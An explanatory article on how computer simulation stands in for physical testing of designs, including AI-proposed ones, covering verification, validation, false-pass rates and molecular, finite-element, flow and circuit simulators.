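# Simulation and in-silico testing as substitutes for physical checks of AI designs

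## What does it mean to check a design in simulation instead of building it?

In-silico testing means using a computer to predict how a design would behave instead of building it and measuring it. The design may be a drug molecule, an aircraft part or an electronic circuit. The program, called a simulator, bases its predictions on a mathematical model of the relevant physics. Scientists began using the method in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). The entry now also lists the newer use of testing a generative AI model's output, such as a proposed material for an engineering project or a novel way of folding a protein.

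Checking a design in simulation matters most when nobody can judge the design by reading it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an Oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous. Suppose someone asks an oracle for an enzyme that breaks down a plastic. The answer is a string of several hundred letters, which a person can then use to make the enzyme. An expert who studies the string usually can't tell whether the enzyme will work, let alone whether it will also do something else.

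Building and testing a design would largely settle whether it works, but it takes time. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design small robots to cross obstacles. The agents ran 16,427 simulations, while the 135 robots that the team built by hand took an estimated 240 hours of assembly, repair and testing, or nearly two hours each. Simulation also avoids creating hazardous objects. If a proposed compound turns out to be a poison, nobody has made any of it, which matters a good deal when the designer is a system that nobody fully trusts.

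The philosopher Eric Winsberg, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, observes that people usually simulate when data are sparse and experiments are impractical or unethical. So they often have the strongest reasons to simulate when they have the least data to check the simulator against.

### From the object to the verdict

A pass in simulation depends on a series of approximations, which a simple part can illustrate. Two bolts hold a flat aluminium bracket to a wall. The bracket is 20 mm wide and 5 mm thick, sticks out 100 mm, and carries a load of 100 newtons (about the weight of ten kilograms) at its tip.

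The chain starts with a physical theory, in this case elasticity, in which metal deforms in proportion to the force on it and springs back when the force is removed. Anything the theory leaves out, such as the slow growth of cracks, is also missing from every later step.

Engineers then simplify the theory to two formulas by assuming that the bar is slender and the wall holds it perfectly rigidly. The peak stress (force per unit of area inside the metal) occurs at the wall and equals 6FL/(bh²), and the sag at the tip equals 4FL³/(Ebh³), where F is the load, L the length, b the width, h the thickness and E the stiffness of the material. For this bracket the formulas give 120 megapascals (MPa) and 2.3 mm. The assumption of a rigid grip introduces some error because the bracket is actually held by two bolts. Winsberg argues that such equations often reflect a compromise between the best description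 of the phenomenon and what a computer can handle.

Most designs have no such formula. A program has to divide the object into small cells and calculate approximate values for each, so it only approximates a solution to the original equations. *A comprehensive high-order solver verification methodology for free fluid flows* (2017) distinguishes several errors at this step: programming mistakes, discretisation error (from the finite size of the cells) and the error that remains when the program stops refining its answer too early. *Grounds for trust* (2019) adds human mistakes in preparing the code and analysing the results.

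The program also needs the stiffness of the alloy, the dimensions and the load as inputs. A data sheet may describe a different batch of metal, and the figure for the load in service may be a guess.

The last element is the pass criterion, the rule that decides whether the simulated results are acceptable. Suppose the bracket passes if its peak stress is below 140 MPa, roughly half of what would permanently bend a common aluminium alloy. A result of 120 MPa is then a pass. But the criterion can be inadequate even if every number is accurate, since a limit on stress will not catch a bracket that sags too far. A simulator that is accurate for one output also may not be accurate for another. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a report from the US National Academies, gives the example of a component whose maximum stress is much more uncertain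 than its average stress. Fidelity, the closeness of a simulator's results to the real object's behaviour, therefore has to be judged separately for each quantity. The reality gap is the difference between the design's simulated and real performance.

### Verification, validation and calibration

Two checks help decide whether to believe the 120 MPa figure. Verification is checking that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation is checking, against measurements, that the equations describe the real object well enough for the purpose. *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020) repeats the engineers' slogan that verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations". According to the summary of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational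 Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998), verification alone involves no claim about the real world.

The bracket can pass either check and fail the other. For a failure of verification, suppose the program divides the bar into five cells along its length and four through its thickness, and reports the stress at the centre of each cell. The true peak lies on the surface, right at the wall, where no cell has its centre, so even a program that is exact at every centre will report a peak of only 81 MPa. A designer who relied on this program could hang 170 newtons from the bracket and still get a passing result, although the equations give a stress of 204 MPa, far above the limit. The designer can find this fault without building a bracket, by making the grid finer. Halving the cells in both directions gives 100 MPa, and halving them twice more gives 110 and then 115, with the remaining error shrinking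 by about half each time. Checking whether and how fast the answer settles as the grid gets finer is the standard test where no exact solution exists, but it works only for the case at hand. The National Research Council warns that good behaviour on any number of test problems cannot prove a complex code free of mistakes.

Even if the grid is fine enough and the program returns 120 MPa, the bracket can still break if its load is part of an engine and shakes up and down hundreds of millions of times. Aluminium alloys of this kind can crack under such treatment at around 100 MPa. The program runs as written, but its equations describe a steady load and contain no term for a growing crack. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) describes this situation, in which the programming and the solution methods are correct but the equations are not.

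Calibration differs from both, though people easily mistake it for validation. It means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches measurements. Say a bench test of the 100 mm bracket shows a sag of 2.9 mm where the formula gives 2.3 mm. An engineer lowers the stiffness E in the program by about a fifth to make the two figures agree. But the extra 0.6 mm came from the bolts, which let the bar tilt slightly at the wall. Sag from bending grows with the cube of the length and sag from tilting only with the square, so the tuned program is right only at 100 mm. For a 50 mm bracket it gives 0.36 mm, while the real one would sag by 0.44 mm. If the limit is 0.4 mm, the short bracket is a false pass, a design that passes in simulation but fails when built. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, which NASA hosts for users of flow simulators, states more generally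 that calibration improves agreement for one class of problems but may make the code less general.

A measurement at another length would have exposed the bad calibration. It therefore matters for which designs and conditions anyone has compared the simulator with measurements. This range is called the simulator's validation domain, and its edges are hard to draw. The National Research Council gives the example of a model of falling balls. The model has drop times for a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball from heights up to 60 metres, and has to predict the fall of a softball from 100 metres. The height is plainly outside the tested range. The softball's size and density lie between those of the other three balls, so one could argue that the ball itself is inside the range, but it also differs in other ways, such as the smoothness of its surface. The Council calls it an open question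 how much to widen the error bars for this. It also notes that a realistic engineering problem has so many parameters that virtually any new case is an extrapolation. This is a particular difficulty for AI designs, because people consult an oracle to get designs that nobody has tried.

Verification has to come before validation because errors can cancel. If a coarse grid understates the stress and an inflated load overstates it, the result may match the bench test, hiding both faults until somebody changes one of them. Winsberg argues that verification and validation are not cleanly separable, since modellers sometimes choose equations to cancel the grid's errors. He seems to be right about those cases, where comparison with measurements tests the equations and the grid only in combination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues objected in 1994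 that validity is a property of logical arguments, and that applying the word to simulations may make people overconfident. Verification and validation each yield an estimate of a difference rather than a plain yes or no, and the intended use determines how large a difference is tolerable.

### Proof, simulation and measurement

A proof about a model, a simulation run and a measurement can all support the claim that this bracket will hold, but in different ways. The stress formula allows a short proof. Stress rises with load and length, so it stays at or below 120 MPa for every load up to 100 newtons and every length up to 100 mm. The proof covers infinitely many cases with certainty, but only for an ideal bar in a rigid grip.

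A simulation run also describes the ideal bar, but only approximately and for a single case. Tyler Burge argued that people may rely on computer-assisted proofs for the same kind of reason that they rely on ordinary mathematics, and Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms extended the argument to simulations. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado replied that this reasoning does not carry over to simulations. We don't trust a person to do sums correctly just because the rules of arithmetic are sound; we look at the person's record. A simulator likewise needs its own empirical record. For checking designs, the reply looks convincing, because many links in the chain (the bolts, the data sheet, the choice of criterion) have nothing to do with mathematics.

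A measurement tests the real bracket, including its bolts, and can reveal an effect that nobody thought to include in the equations. But it covers only one specimen on one day, with an imperfect gauge, and engineers need a further argument to show that the next bracket off the line will behave the same way in an engine. Simulation is sometimes the better evidence. A simulation of the solar system, for example, represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. But astronomers have checked its equations against the same few planets for centuries, while a newly invented molecule or machine has no such record of checks.

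### The false-pass rate

When a design passes in simulation, its user still needs to know how likely it is to fail in reality. This probability is the false-pass rate, and Nehme and colleagues define their "sim-to-real gap" the same way. It can be much larger than the simulator's error rate because it also depends on what share of the candidates would work in reality.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 designs are sound, meaning they would work if built, and a simulator is right 95% of the time on both sound and unsound designs. The average results are as follows.

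| | Pass in simulation | Fail in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound designs | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Unsound designs | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

Half of all passes are false. The simulator is wrong about only one unsound design in twenty, but there are nineteen times as many unsound designs as sound ones, and their few errors add up to as many passes as the sound designs produce. In general, if s is the share of sound designs, p the chance that a sound design passes and u the chance that an unsound one does, then

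false-pass rate = u(1 − s) / [u(1 − s) + ps].

With the same simulator, the share of passes that are false drops to 5% if half the candidates are sound and rises to 84% if only 1% are. Improving the simulator to 99% accuracy also helps, reducing the share to about 16% for the original 1,000 designs. So a reader can't reliably estimate the false-pass rate from a claim that a simulator is "95% accurate" without also knowing where the designs came from.

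The quantity u tends to get too little attention. The philosopher Wendy Parker has argued for testing simulations in general by something close to it, namely whether the program would have been unlikely to give this result if the hypothesis were false. She complains that much evaluation consists of comparing simulated output with observed data. The table is also too favourable to the simulator in one respect, because it gives every unsound design the same small chance of passing. An optimiser that keeps the highest scorers will tend to collect the designs that the simulator gets wrong.

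The opposite mistake is rejecting a design that would have worked. In the table this happens to 2.5 of the 50 sound designs, or 5%, and they make up less than 0.3% of the rejects. A stricter pass criterion usually reduces false passes but rejects more sound designs. Rejecting a sound design loses whatever it would have been worth, though an oracle can often supply another candidate. A false pass leads to a wasted build at best, and to an accident if the first real test takes place in service. Wrongly rejected designs are also harder to notice. Building the 95 passes would show that about half of them fail, but finding the two or three sound designs among the rejects would mean building all 905.

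## How do molecular simulations judge a compound, a protein or a material?

Whether a compound sticks to a protein depends on how individual atoms attract and repel each other, so a chemist can't treat the molecules as a continuous material with one stiffness, as an engineer can with the bracket. Molecular simulations therefore start from the potential energy of an arrangement of atoms, which is low when the atoms sit at distances where attraction and repulsion balance, and rises when they are pushed together or pulled apart. The methods differ in how they calculate this energy and in how many arrangements they examine.

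### Following the atoms

Molecular dynamics computes how atoms move over time. The program starts with a position for every atom, such as those of an enzyme in a box of water, and uses a formula called a force field to calculate the energy U from all the positions. A traditional force field treats each chemical bond as a spring with energy ½K(r − r₀)², where r is the bond's length, r₀ its resting length and K its stiffness. Other terms cover bending, twisting, electrical forces and the repulsion that keeps atoms from overlapping. Chemists fit the constants to measurements and quantum calculations.

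The force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy, F = −dU/dx, and Newton's second law gives the atom's acceleration, F/m. The program moves every atom a tiny distance, recalculates the forces and repeats. Each time step must be much shorter than the fastest vibration, that of a hydrogen atom on its bond, which takes about 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). *Forces are not Enough* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used steps of 0.25 to 2 femtoseconds for systems ranging from a solid battery material to a small peptide.

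Scientists use averages over the whole trajectory, such as the density or the rate at which molecules diffuse, and don't expect the computed path of any one atom to be right. In a long enough run at temperature T, the system visits each arrangement of atoms with a probability proportional to exp(−U/kT), where U is the arrangement's potential energy and k is Boltzmann's constant. The average over time therefore matches the average over all the arrangements that matter at that temperature.

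Few simulations run long enough to capture slow events. Many proteins take a millisecond or more to fold or change shape, and simulating a millisecond takes 10¹² steps of one femtosecond each. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the steps cannot be divided among computers and run at the same time. At a thousand steps per second, the run would last about 32 years. An AI-designed enzyme might pass a shorter test by keeping its intended shape for a simulated microsecond, or a billion steps, but an enzyme that typically unfolds after a millisecond would nearly always pass the same test.

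Enhanced sampling makes rare events happen sooner in a simulation. In metadynamics, a common version, the user picks a coordinate such as the twist around a bond, and the program adds a little artificial energy wherever the molecule has already been. This gradually fills the valleys in the energy landscape and pushes the molecule over the barriers between them. The program records the energy it adds so that it can reconstruct the original landscape afterwards. Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues (2024), in *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction*, used metadynamics to study how bulky side groups move in a crystal with optoelectronic uses. Some distorted shapes appeared only late in an ordinary 100-nanosecond run, a sign that it was far too short, so they ran two metadynamics simulations of a microsecond each. Metadynamics may never show a slow motion that the user's chosen coordinate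 doesn't capture.

### Docking

Drug candidates are usually judged by how tightly they bind to their target protein, and docking is the quick way to estimate this. The program holds the protein more or less rigid, tries the small molecule in many positions and orientations, and scores each pose with a formula that favours good contacts. Docking ignores most of the motion that molecular dynamics simulates over a billion steps, so it is fast enough to screen libraries of millions of molecules. A candidate usually passes if it ranks near the top. The score is only a rough guide to binding strength, and an optimiser can exploit its errors.

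The CACHE contest (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-Finding Experiments) tests such predictions in the laboratory. Its first round targeted one part of LRRK2, a protein implicated in inherited Parkinson's disease. According to *CACHE Challenge #1*, no known molecule bound to this part. Entrants worked from a structure of the protein with nothing bound to it, and each could propose up to 100 molecules. Experimenters then measured whether those molecules bound.

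*Cache* reports that one team combined docking with molecular dynamics and expert selection and got a single hit. The team built on that molecule in a second round and found four more potential binders. Two of them had a dissociation constant (the concentration at which half the protein molecules are bound, so lower means tighter binding) below 150 micromolar, which is still weak for a drug. A second type of assay partly confirmed only one of the hits. *Active Learning-Guided Hit Optimization for the Leucine-Rich Repeat Kinase 2 WDR Domain* reports that another team had five confirmed hits in the first round, and describes its entry as a winning one.

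If both teams used their full allowance of 100, their false-pass rates in the first round were 99% and 95%. High rates are expected because very few molecules in a commercial library bind to any given protein. A list with five binders in a hundred is useful to a laboratory that can test all hundred, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests.

### Free-energy calculation

A slower method estimates the binding strength itself. Chemists express this as a free energy, ΔG = kT ln K_d, where K_d is the dissociation constant. At room temperature kT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), so an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted K_d by a factor of exp(1/0.59), or about 5, and an error of 2 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of about 30.

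Simulating a molecule as it drifts into its pocket would take far too long. The program instead compares two similar molecules, A and B, by gradually turning one into the other, which no real molecule does. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review, gives the formula on which this rests:

ΔG(A→B) = −kT ln ⟨exp(−(U_B − U_A)/kT)⟩_A

The program simulates A, takes many snapshots, and calculates for each one how much the energy would change if B replaced A. The angle brackets mean an average over the snapshots. The program does this once in the protein and once in water, and subtracting one result from the other gives the difference in binding strength between A and B.

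The exponential lets a few rare snapshots dominate the average. Suppose that the swap would raise the energy by 5 kcal/mol in 99 snapshots out of 100 and lower it by 5 in the remaining one. That one snapshot brings ΔG down to about −2.3 kcal/mol. A run too short to include it would give +5, an error of more than 7. Programs reduce the problem by passing through a series of hybrids between A and B, each only slightly different from the last. Ross, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations*, used 12 such stages for most pairs and simulated each for 20 nanoseconds. At 4 femtoseconds per step, that makes 60 million steps in the protein and another 60 million in water. *Alchemical Free Energy Estimators and Molecular Dynamics Engines* reports that a prediction takes hours with enough processors working in parallel.

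Ross and colleagues compared such calculations with measurements for 1,237 compounds. The typical (root-mean-square) error in the difference between two compounds was 1.25 kcal/mol, equivalent to a factor of about 8 in binding strength. Of 13,732 predicted differences, 57.5% were within 1 kcal/mol of the measured value and 12.9% were off by more than 2 kcal/mol. Different assays of the same compounds also disagreed, with a typical discrepancy of 0.91 kcal/mol. The simulations put roughly three in four pairs of compounds in the right order (a rank correlation of 0.51), whereas two assays agreed on the order of about 86% of pairs.

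A compound usually passes here if the simulation predicts that it will bind more tightly than an existing one by some margin. If the predicted margin is 1 kcal/mol and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.25 kcal/mol, there is about a 21% chance that the new compound binds no better. The risk is higher for a compound chosen because it scored best among many.

These figures are probably close to a best case. Ross and colleagues work for Schrödinger, which sells the program they tested, and they already had the measured values. They also repaired many of the inputs. For one protein, it was unclear whether some of the compounds carried an extra proton, and including both forms reduced the error from 2.10 to 1.60 kcal/mol. They tried to make changes that a user could also justify for an untested compound, but a user without measurements has fewer signs that an input needs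 repair. *Estimation of Absolute Binding Free Energies for Drugs That Bind Multiple Proteins* is more cautious, describing errors near 1 kcal/mol as achievable when the compounds carry the same charge but often several kcal/mol on large data sets.

That caution applies to comparisons between similar molecules. Predicting a single molecule's binding strength from scratch, which an AI system's new compound may require, is generally harder. Bhati, Wan and Coveney (2024), in *Equilibrium and Nonequilibrium Ensemble Methods*, nonetheless report errors below 1 kcal/mol for 219 complexes, using ensembles of repeated simulations. These errors are lower than Ross and colleagues' figure even though the problem should be harder, so it would be good to see the result repeated on compounds nobody had measured beforehand.

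### Density functional theory and the crystal tests

Traditional force fields do not include electrons, although electrons hold atoms together. Quantum mechanics can in principle give the energy exactly, but the equation involves the positions of all the electrons at once, and nobody can solve it for a large system. Density functional theory (DFT) instead uses the electron density, a single number at each point in space. The energy depends only on this density, but physicists do not know the exact rule for calculating one part of the energy, called the exchange-correlation functional, so they approximate it. Many approximations let an electron repel itself, which does not happen in reality. Hybrid functionals reduce this error but require roughly ten times as much computation. Two programs that use the same functional share its errors, however accurately each solves the equations.

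A proposed crystal structure passes if its energy is the lowest among the alternatives or within a few kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol) of the lowest. One drug molecule can often pack into several different crystals, called polymorphs, and a more stable one that turns up late can make a medicine dissolve differently. The companion report on the ranking phase of the same blind test, also titled *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction*, puts the error of commonly used DFT functionals at about 3 kJ/mol (0.7 kcal/mol). Polymorphs typically differ by only 1 to 2 kJ/mol. If errors in the energy difference follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 kJ/mol, DFT will put two forms 1.5 kJ/mol apart in the right order only about 69% of the time.

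The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has run these blind tests since 1999. The organisers collect unpublished crystal structures, give the entrants little more than a diagram of each molecule, and compare the predictions with the measured crystals. The seventh test, which ran from October 2020 to June 2022, had seven targets. In the first phase, 22 groups could submit up to 1,500 structures per target. For the first target, a large molecule containing silicon and iodine, 6 of 14 submissions included the measured crystal. The organisers initially found only one possible match because their comparison program had hit an internal limit. Hunnisett and colleagues caught the fault when other comparison methods produced different results.

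In the second phase, 22 groups ranked ready-made lists of 100 or 500 structures for five targets. The results varied a good deal with the molecule:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Salt of an antibiotic, two known forms | 14 of 17 groups put the two forms in the right order; every DFT method also ranked the stable form first on the whole list |
| Small agrochemical, two forms of interest | 5 of 20 groups ranked the form that is stable below 55°C above the other |
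| Large drug-like molecule, two solved forms | No method placed either form within 3 kJ/mol of the lowest energy |

The agrochemical's two forms differed by only 1 to 2 kJ/mol in many of the calculations, which is too little for DFT to separate them reliably. One group got the order right only after it added the effect of heat, which a calculation on a motionless crystal leaves out. The failure on the large molecule is harder to interpret. Chemists have detected eight forms of it without solvent and solved the structures of only two, so the most stable form may be one that they have yet to solve or even make. The ranking report cites an estimate that chemists have yet to solve or make the most stable form of 15% to 45% of compounds. One participating group also used simulation to show that the first room-temperature structure of the large molecule was wrong. The three best groups, all of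 which used DFT, agreed with experiment on the other four targets within the expected error.

This is a strong record, but Hunnisett and colleagues report that the most reliable predictions take millions of processor-hours. The record also covers only stability. Standard methods do not model how a crystal starts to form and grow, and they always predict some crystals that nobody ever observes. A material with a low calculated energy may therefore be impossible to make.

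### Learned potentials

Machine-learned interatomic potentials are meant to come close to the accuracy of DFT with drastically less computation, as *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems* (2025) describes. Researchers run DFT on many arrangements of atoms and record the energy of each arrangement and the force on every atom. They train a model, usually a neural network, to reproduce these values from the atoms' positions. A single calculation on 100 atoms supplies one energy and 300 force components, so the forces provide most of the data. The trained model then replaces the force field in molecular dynamics.

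One group in the crystal test, using the method described in *Genarris 3.0*, trained a separate potential for each target and used it to relax and rank the structures. This approach did consistently well overall, and the trained potentials ran orders of magnitude faster than DFT. For the antibiotic salt, however, it ranked the stable form only 20th, 5.6 kJ/mol above its lowest-energy structure.

For years developers judged models that predict the forces on atoms mainly by their average force error on test arrangements. In 2022 Fu and colleagues showed that this error is a poor guide to how well a model performs in a simulation. They trained nine models on the same data and ran each on 64 water molecules for up to 500 picoseconds, or 500,000 steps. GemNet-T had the lowest force error, but its simulations broke down after 25 picoseconds on average. NequIP had about twice its force error, yet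 it completed every run and gave accurate results. SphereNet had the highest error and also completed every run, but its simulated water had the wrong structure and diffused at the wrong rate.

The test arrangements came from the same trajectory as the training data, so the average error covered only arrangements similar to those in the training data. A simulation eventually reaches an arrangement unlike any of these. If the model predicts an enormous force there, the atoms move into an even stranger arrangement, where its predictions are worse still. GemNet-T's simulation collapsed after about 25,000 steps, and a fault that rare could easily go unnoticed in an average over 10,000 test structures. Neither shorter time steps nor nine times as much data of the same kind helped.

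Newer models are trained on far more varied data, and their developers call them universal because they cover most of the periodic table. In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) tested six of them against measurements of about 1,500 minerals. They counted a run as failed if it broke down within 50 picoseconds or got a property wrong by more than 100%. Two older models, CHGNet and M3GNet, failed on more than 85% of the minerals, while ORB and MatterSim completed every run. Energy and force errors early in a run poorly predicted whether it would later break down.

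The main problem for the best models was accuracy rather than stability. Mannan and colleagues put the acceptable error in density at 2% to 3%, and even the best models exceeded it. Two further models with much larger training sets, UMA and MACE-OMAT, completed every run but had average density errors of 5.3% and 6.9%. Errors in stiffness were larger, and ORB, one of the two most stable models, missed the measured elastic constants by more than 80% on average. UMA, trained on about 500 million structures, was off by 79% on Young's modulus, the quantity E in the formula for the bracket's sag. Stiffness depends on how quickly the forces change as the atoms shift, and a model can fit the forces quite well but get this rate wrong.

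Developers could miss such errors because they usually test these models against more DFT results, which shows how well a model imitates DFT but not how well the model or DFT matches a real mineral. The minerals in *UniFFBench* are a hard test because some structures contain up to 23 elements and some are at extreme pressures, so the models might do better on a simple alloy. Mannan and colleagues also found larger errors for kinds of material that were rare in the training data. A designer can check how well the training data covers a material before trusting a result.

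## How do finite-element, flow and circuit simulations judge a machine or a chip?

A machine part contains too many atoms to simulate individually. Engineers instead use simulators that treat the metal as a continuous material, as with the bracket, and treat air and electric current in much the same way. Industry has relied on these simulators for decades, and chip makers in particular have kept some record of how often simulated designs worked when built.

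### The finite-element method

The finite-element method is the usual way to find the stresses in a solid part. A program divides the part into small blocks, called elements, that meet at points called nodes. It solves only for how far each node moves under the load and assumes a simple pattern of movement between nodes, such as a straight-line change.

Suppose someone pulls the aluminium bracket lengthwise with 100 newtons instead of hanging a weight from it, and the program uses two elements of 50 mm each. Each element behaves like a spring of stiffness k = EA/a, where E is the stiffness of the metal (70,000 MPa), A the area of the cross-section (100 mm²) and a the element's length. That gives 140,000 newtons per millimetre. The node at the wall cannot move. The forces on the middle node have to balance, and so do those on the tip, which gives two equations for their displacements u₁ and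 u₂:

2k·u₁ − k·u₂ = 0

−k·u₁ + k·u₂ = 100

Engineers write such a system as Ku = f. The stiffness matrix K collects the coefficients from all the elements, u lists the unknown displacements and f lists the loads. Here the solution is about 0.0007 mm for the middle node and 0.0014 mm for the tip. The program then calculates the stress from these displacements. Each element has stretched by 0.0007 mm over 50 mm, and multiplying that ratio by E gives 1 MPa. A real analysis follows the same steps with thousands or millions of nodes, each of which can usually move in three directions.

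Two elements are enough for pulling because the displacement really does grow in a straight line. Bending is harder. A bent bar curves, but the sides of the simplest rectangular element stay straight, so the element can only imitate the curve by skewing, which takes energy that the real bar doesn't need. The simulated bar comes out too stiff, a fault called shear locking. For a single layer of such elements, the bending stiffness is too high by a factor of 1 + ½(a/h)², where h is the thickness of the bar (this ignores the slight sideways shrinking of stretched metal). With 100 newtons hanging from the tip again, the bracket gives these results:

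| Elements along the bracket | Sag at the tip (mm) | Stress at the wall (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 38 |
| 20 | 1.53 | 78 |
| 40 | 2.03 | 105 |
| 80 | 2.22 | 116 |
| 160 | 2.27 | 119 |
| Beam formula | 2.29 | 120 |

The coarse meshes make the bracket look too strong, as the coarse grid did earlier. With a ten-element mesh, the bracket would pass even under a load of 360 newtons.

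Software makers know this problem well. *About element formulation and integration*, part of the manual for the widely used commercial program Abaqus, describes a similar cantilever as a classic test of an element. *Cantilever beam*, from the documentation of the open-source program femorph-solver, reports a sag about 10% too small with 20 simple brick elements along the beam and about 2% too small with 40. Better elements remove most of the error. If the program measures the skewing only at the centre of each element, where the straight-sided pattern gives the right value, five elements give the bracket a sag of 2.27 mm instead of 0.25 mm. *Orientation in Extended Position-Based Dynamics* (2026) reports tests of this kind of remedy on increasingly slender rods. With the remedy, the error no longer grew as the rods got thinner, and a single element with a curved pattern of displacement came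 within 0.1% of the formula. The choice of element matters even more when an optimiser searches for stiff designs, because it can exploit the false stiffness, as in the checkerboard patterns seen in some optimised structures.

### Mesh convergence and sharp corners

In a mesh-convergence study, engineers refine the mesh to see whether the answer settles, as in the earlier check of the bracket's grid. Once the elements are small enough, the error should shrink like Chᵖ, where h now stands for element size and C and p are constants. femorph-solver's *Mesh-refinement convergence* gives p as 2 for a good element in a bending beam, so halving the element size should cut the error to a quarter.

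That rule can also be used to estimate the remaining error. In the table, going from 80 to 160 elements adds about 0.05 mm to the sag. If that step removed three quarters of the error, a third of 0.05 mm is still missing, and adding it gives a sag of 2.29 mm, the same as the formula. The rule would have failed on the coarser meshes, where going from 5 to 10 elements adds 0.51 mm and going from 10 to 20 adds 0.76 mm. Changes that grow with each refinement are a sign that the mesh is still much too coarse.

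A careless mesh-refinement study can mislead. *Bézier B̄ Projection* (2017) describes a test on a beam a thousand times as long as it was thick, in which the error of the simplest elements hardly changed as the mesh got finer. By the locking formula above, ten elements would give about 0.02% of the true sag for such a beam, and twenty would give about 0.08%. The answer quadruples, but both values look like zero on a graph, so someone who only checks that the line is flat may conclude that the answer has settled.

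The study also has to track the quantity that the pass criterion uses. In an example from *Expert Tips*, published by the software vendor MIDAS, a beam modeled with 128 triangular elements had a reasonable deflection, but its stress was still far from correct. Each triangle can hold only one value of stress, while the stress in a bent beam varies from top to bottom.

Some calculated stresses never settle as the elements shrink. Suppose a machinist cuts the bracket and its wall plate from one block, and the drawing shows a sharp inside corner where they meet. According to the equations of elasticity, the stress at that corner is infinite. Near a right-angled corner, the stress grows roughly as r^(−0.46), where r is the distance from the corner, so halving the element size raises the highest reported stress by a factor of about 1.37. If 2 mm elements give 100 MPa, 1 mm elements give 137 MPa,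 0.5 mm elements give 188 MPa and 0.25 mm elements give 258 MPa.

With a limit of 140 MPa, the bracket passes on the first two meshes and fails on the next two. The program solves its equations correctly, but the drawing leaves out the small radius that every real corner has. Soft metal also yields slightly before the stress gets very high. Adding the radius to the model makes the calculated stress settle at a value that depends on that radius. Without the radius, a designer can get a pass by not refining the mesh.

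### Manufactured solutions

A mesh study can't detect a program that converges to a wrong answer. If a programming mistake makes every element 1% too stiff, the sag will converge at the expected rate to a value 1% too small. The method of manufactured solutions is designed to catch this kind of error. The tester invents an answer, uses the equations to work out what load would produce it, then runs the program with that load and checks whether it returns the invented answer.

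For a bar that stretches lengthwise, the equation is EA·u″ + q = 0, where u″ is the second derivative of the displacement along the bar and q is the pulling force per millimetre of length. The tester might choose u = sin(πx/L) millimetres, where x is the position along the bar. Differentiating twice and substituting into the equation gives q = EA(π/L)²·sin(πx/L). A correct program has to reproduce the sine curve under this load, even though nobody would load a real bar this way. Its largest error might be 0.04 mm on a coarse mesh, then 0.01 and 0.0025 mm as the mesh gets finer. A program with the 1% slip would show errors of about 0.05, 0.02 and 0.0125 mm, and with further refinement the error would level off near 0.01 mm.

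The method works even for equations that nobody can solve by hand, because differentiating an invented answer is much easier than finding a real one. But it tests only the parts of the program that the invented answer uses. It is also only a test of verification, so the program that missed the growing crack in the shaking bracket would pass it.

### Flow simulation

To simulate air or water moving past a design, a program usually divides the surrounding space into cells and calculates how much mass and momentum crosses each face. The Navier–Stokes equations describe such flows very well, including turbulent ones. But a turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes, and a program that solves the equations directly needs cells small enough to capture the smallest eddies.

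A wing that measures half a metre from front to back, in air moving at 30 metres per second, has a Reynolds number (speed times length divided by the air's kinematic viscosity) of about one million. The ratio between the largest and smallest eddies grows roughly as the Reynolds number to the power ¾, so the smallest are around 16 micrometres across. Filling a half-metre cube with cells of that size takes about 3 × 10¹³ cells, and the simulation needs some 30,000 time steps to follow the flow past the wing once. At a billion cell updates per second, that would take about 30 years.

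Most design work therefore solves for the flow averaged over time. Averaging introduces an unknown that the averaged equations don't determine, which is the momentum the eddies carry. A turbulence model estimates it, commonly by treating the eddies as if they made the air more viscous, with constants fitted to measurements of simple flows. The wing may then need only a few million cells.

This choice introduces an error that no finer mesh will remove. Air that flows smoothly along a wing resembles the flows used to set the constants, so the predicted drag may be good. Air that has separated from the surface, as it does near a stall, resembles them much less. Two well-regarded turbulence models can give different results for the same wing on the same mesh even if neither program has a bug, and both will pass a convergence study. Large-eddy simulation computes the large eddies and models only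 the small ones, which often helps with separated flow but takes far more computation than averaging.

### Circuits as voltages

Circuit simulators work at two levels of detail. The more detailed kind is named after SPICE, a program that the University of California, Berkeley, released in the 1970s. These simulators calculate the voltage at every junction in the circuit. They use the rule that the currents flowing into a junction add up to zero, and a formula for each component, called a device model, that gives the current from the voltage.

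For example, suppose a 1-volt supply drives a current through a 1,000-ohm resistor and then through a diode, whose device model is I = 10⁻¹⁴·(exp(V/0.026) − 1) amperes, where V is the voltage across the diode. The current through the resistor, (1 − V)/1,000, must equal the current through the diode. No simple rearrangement gives V, so the program starts with a guess, replaces the diode's curve with a straight line near that guess, solves for a better value and repeats. The result is 0.63 volts and 0.37 milliamperes. In a larger circuit, each round solves a system of equations of the same form as Ku = f, with voltages instead of displacements. If the signal changes over time, the program has to find a new solution at every time step.

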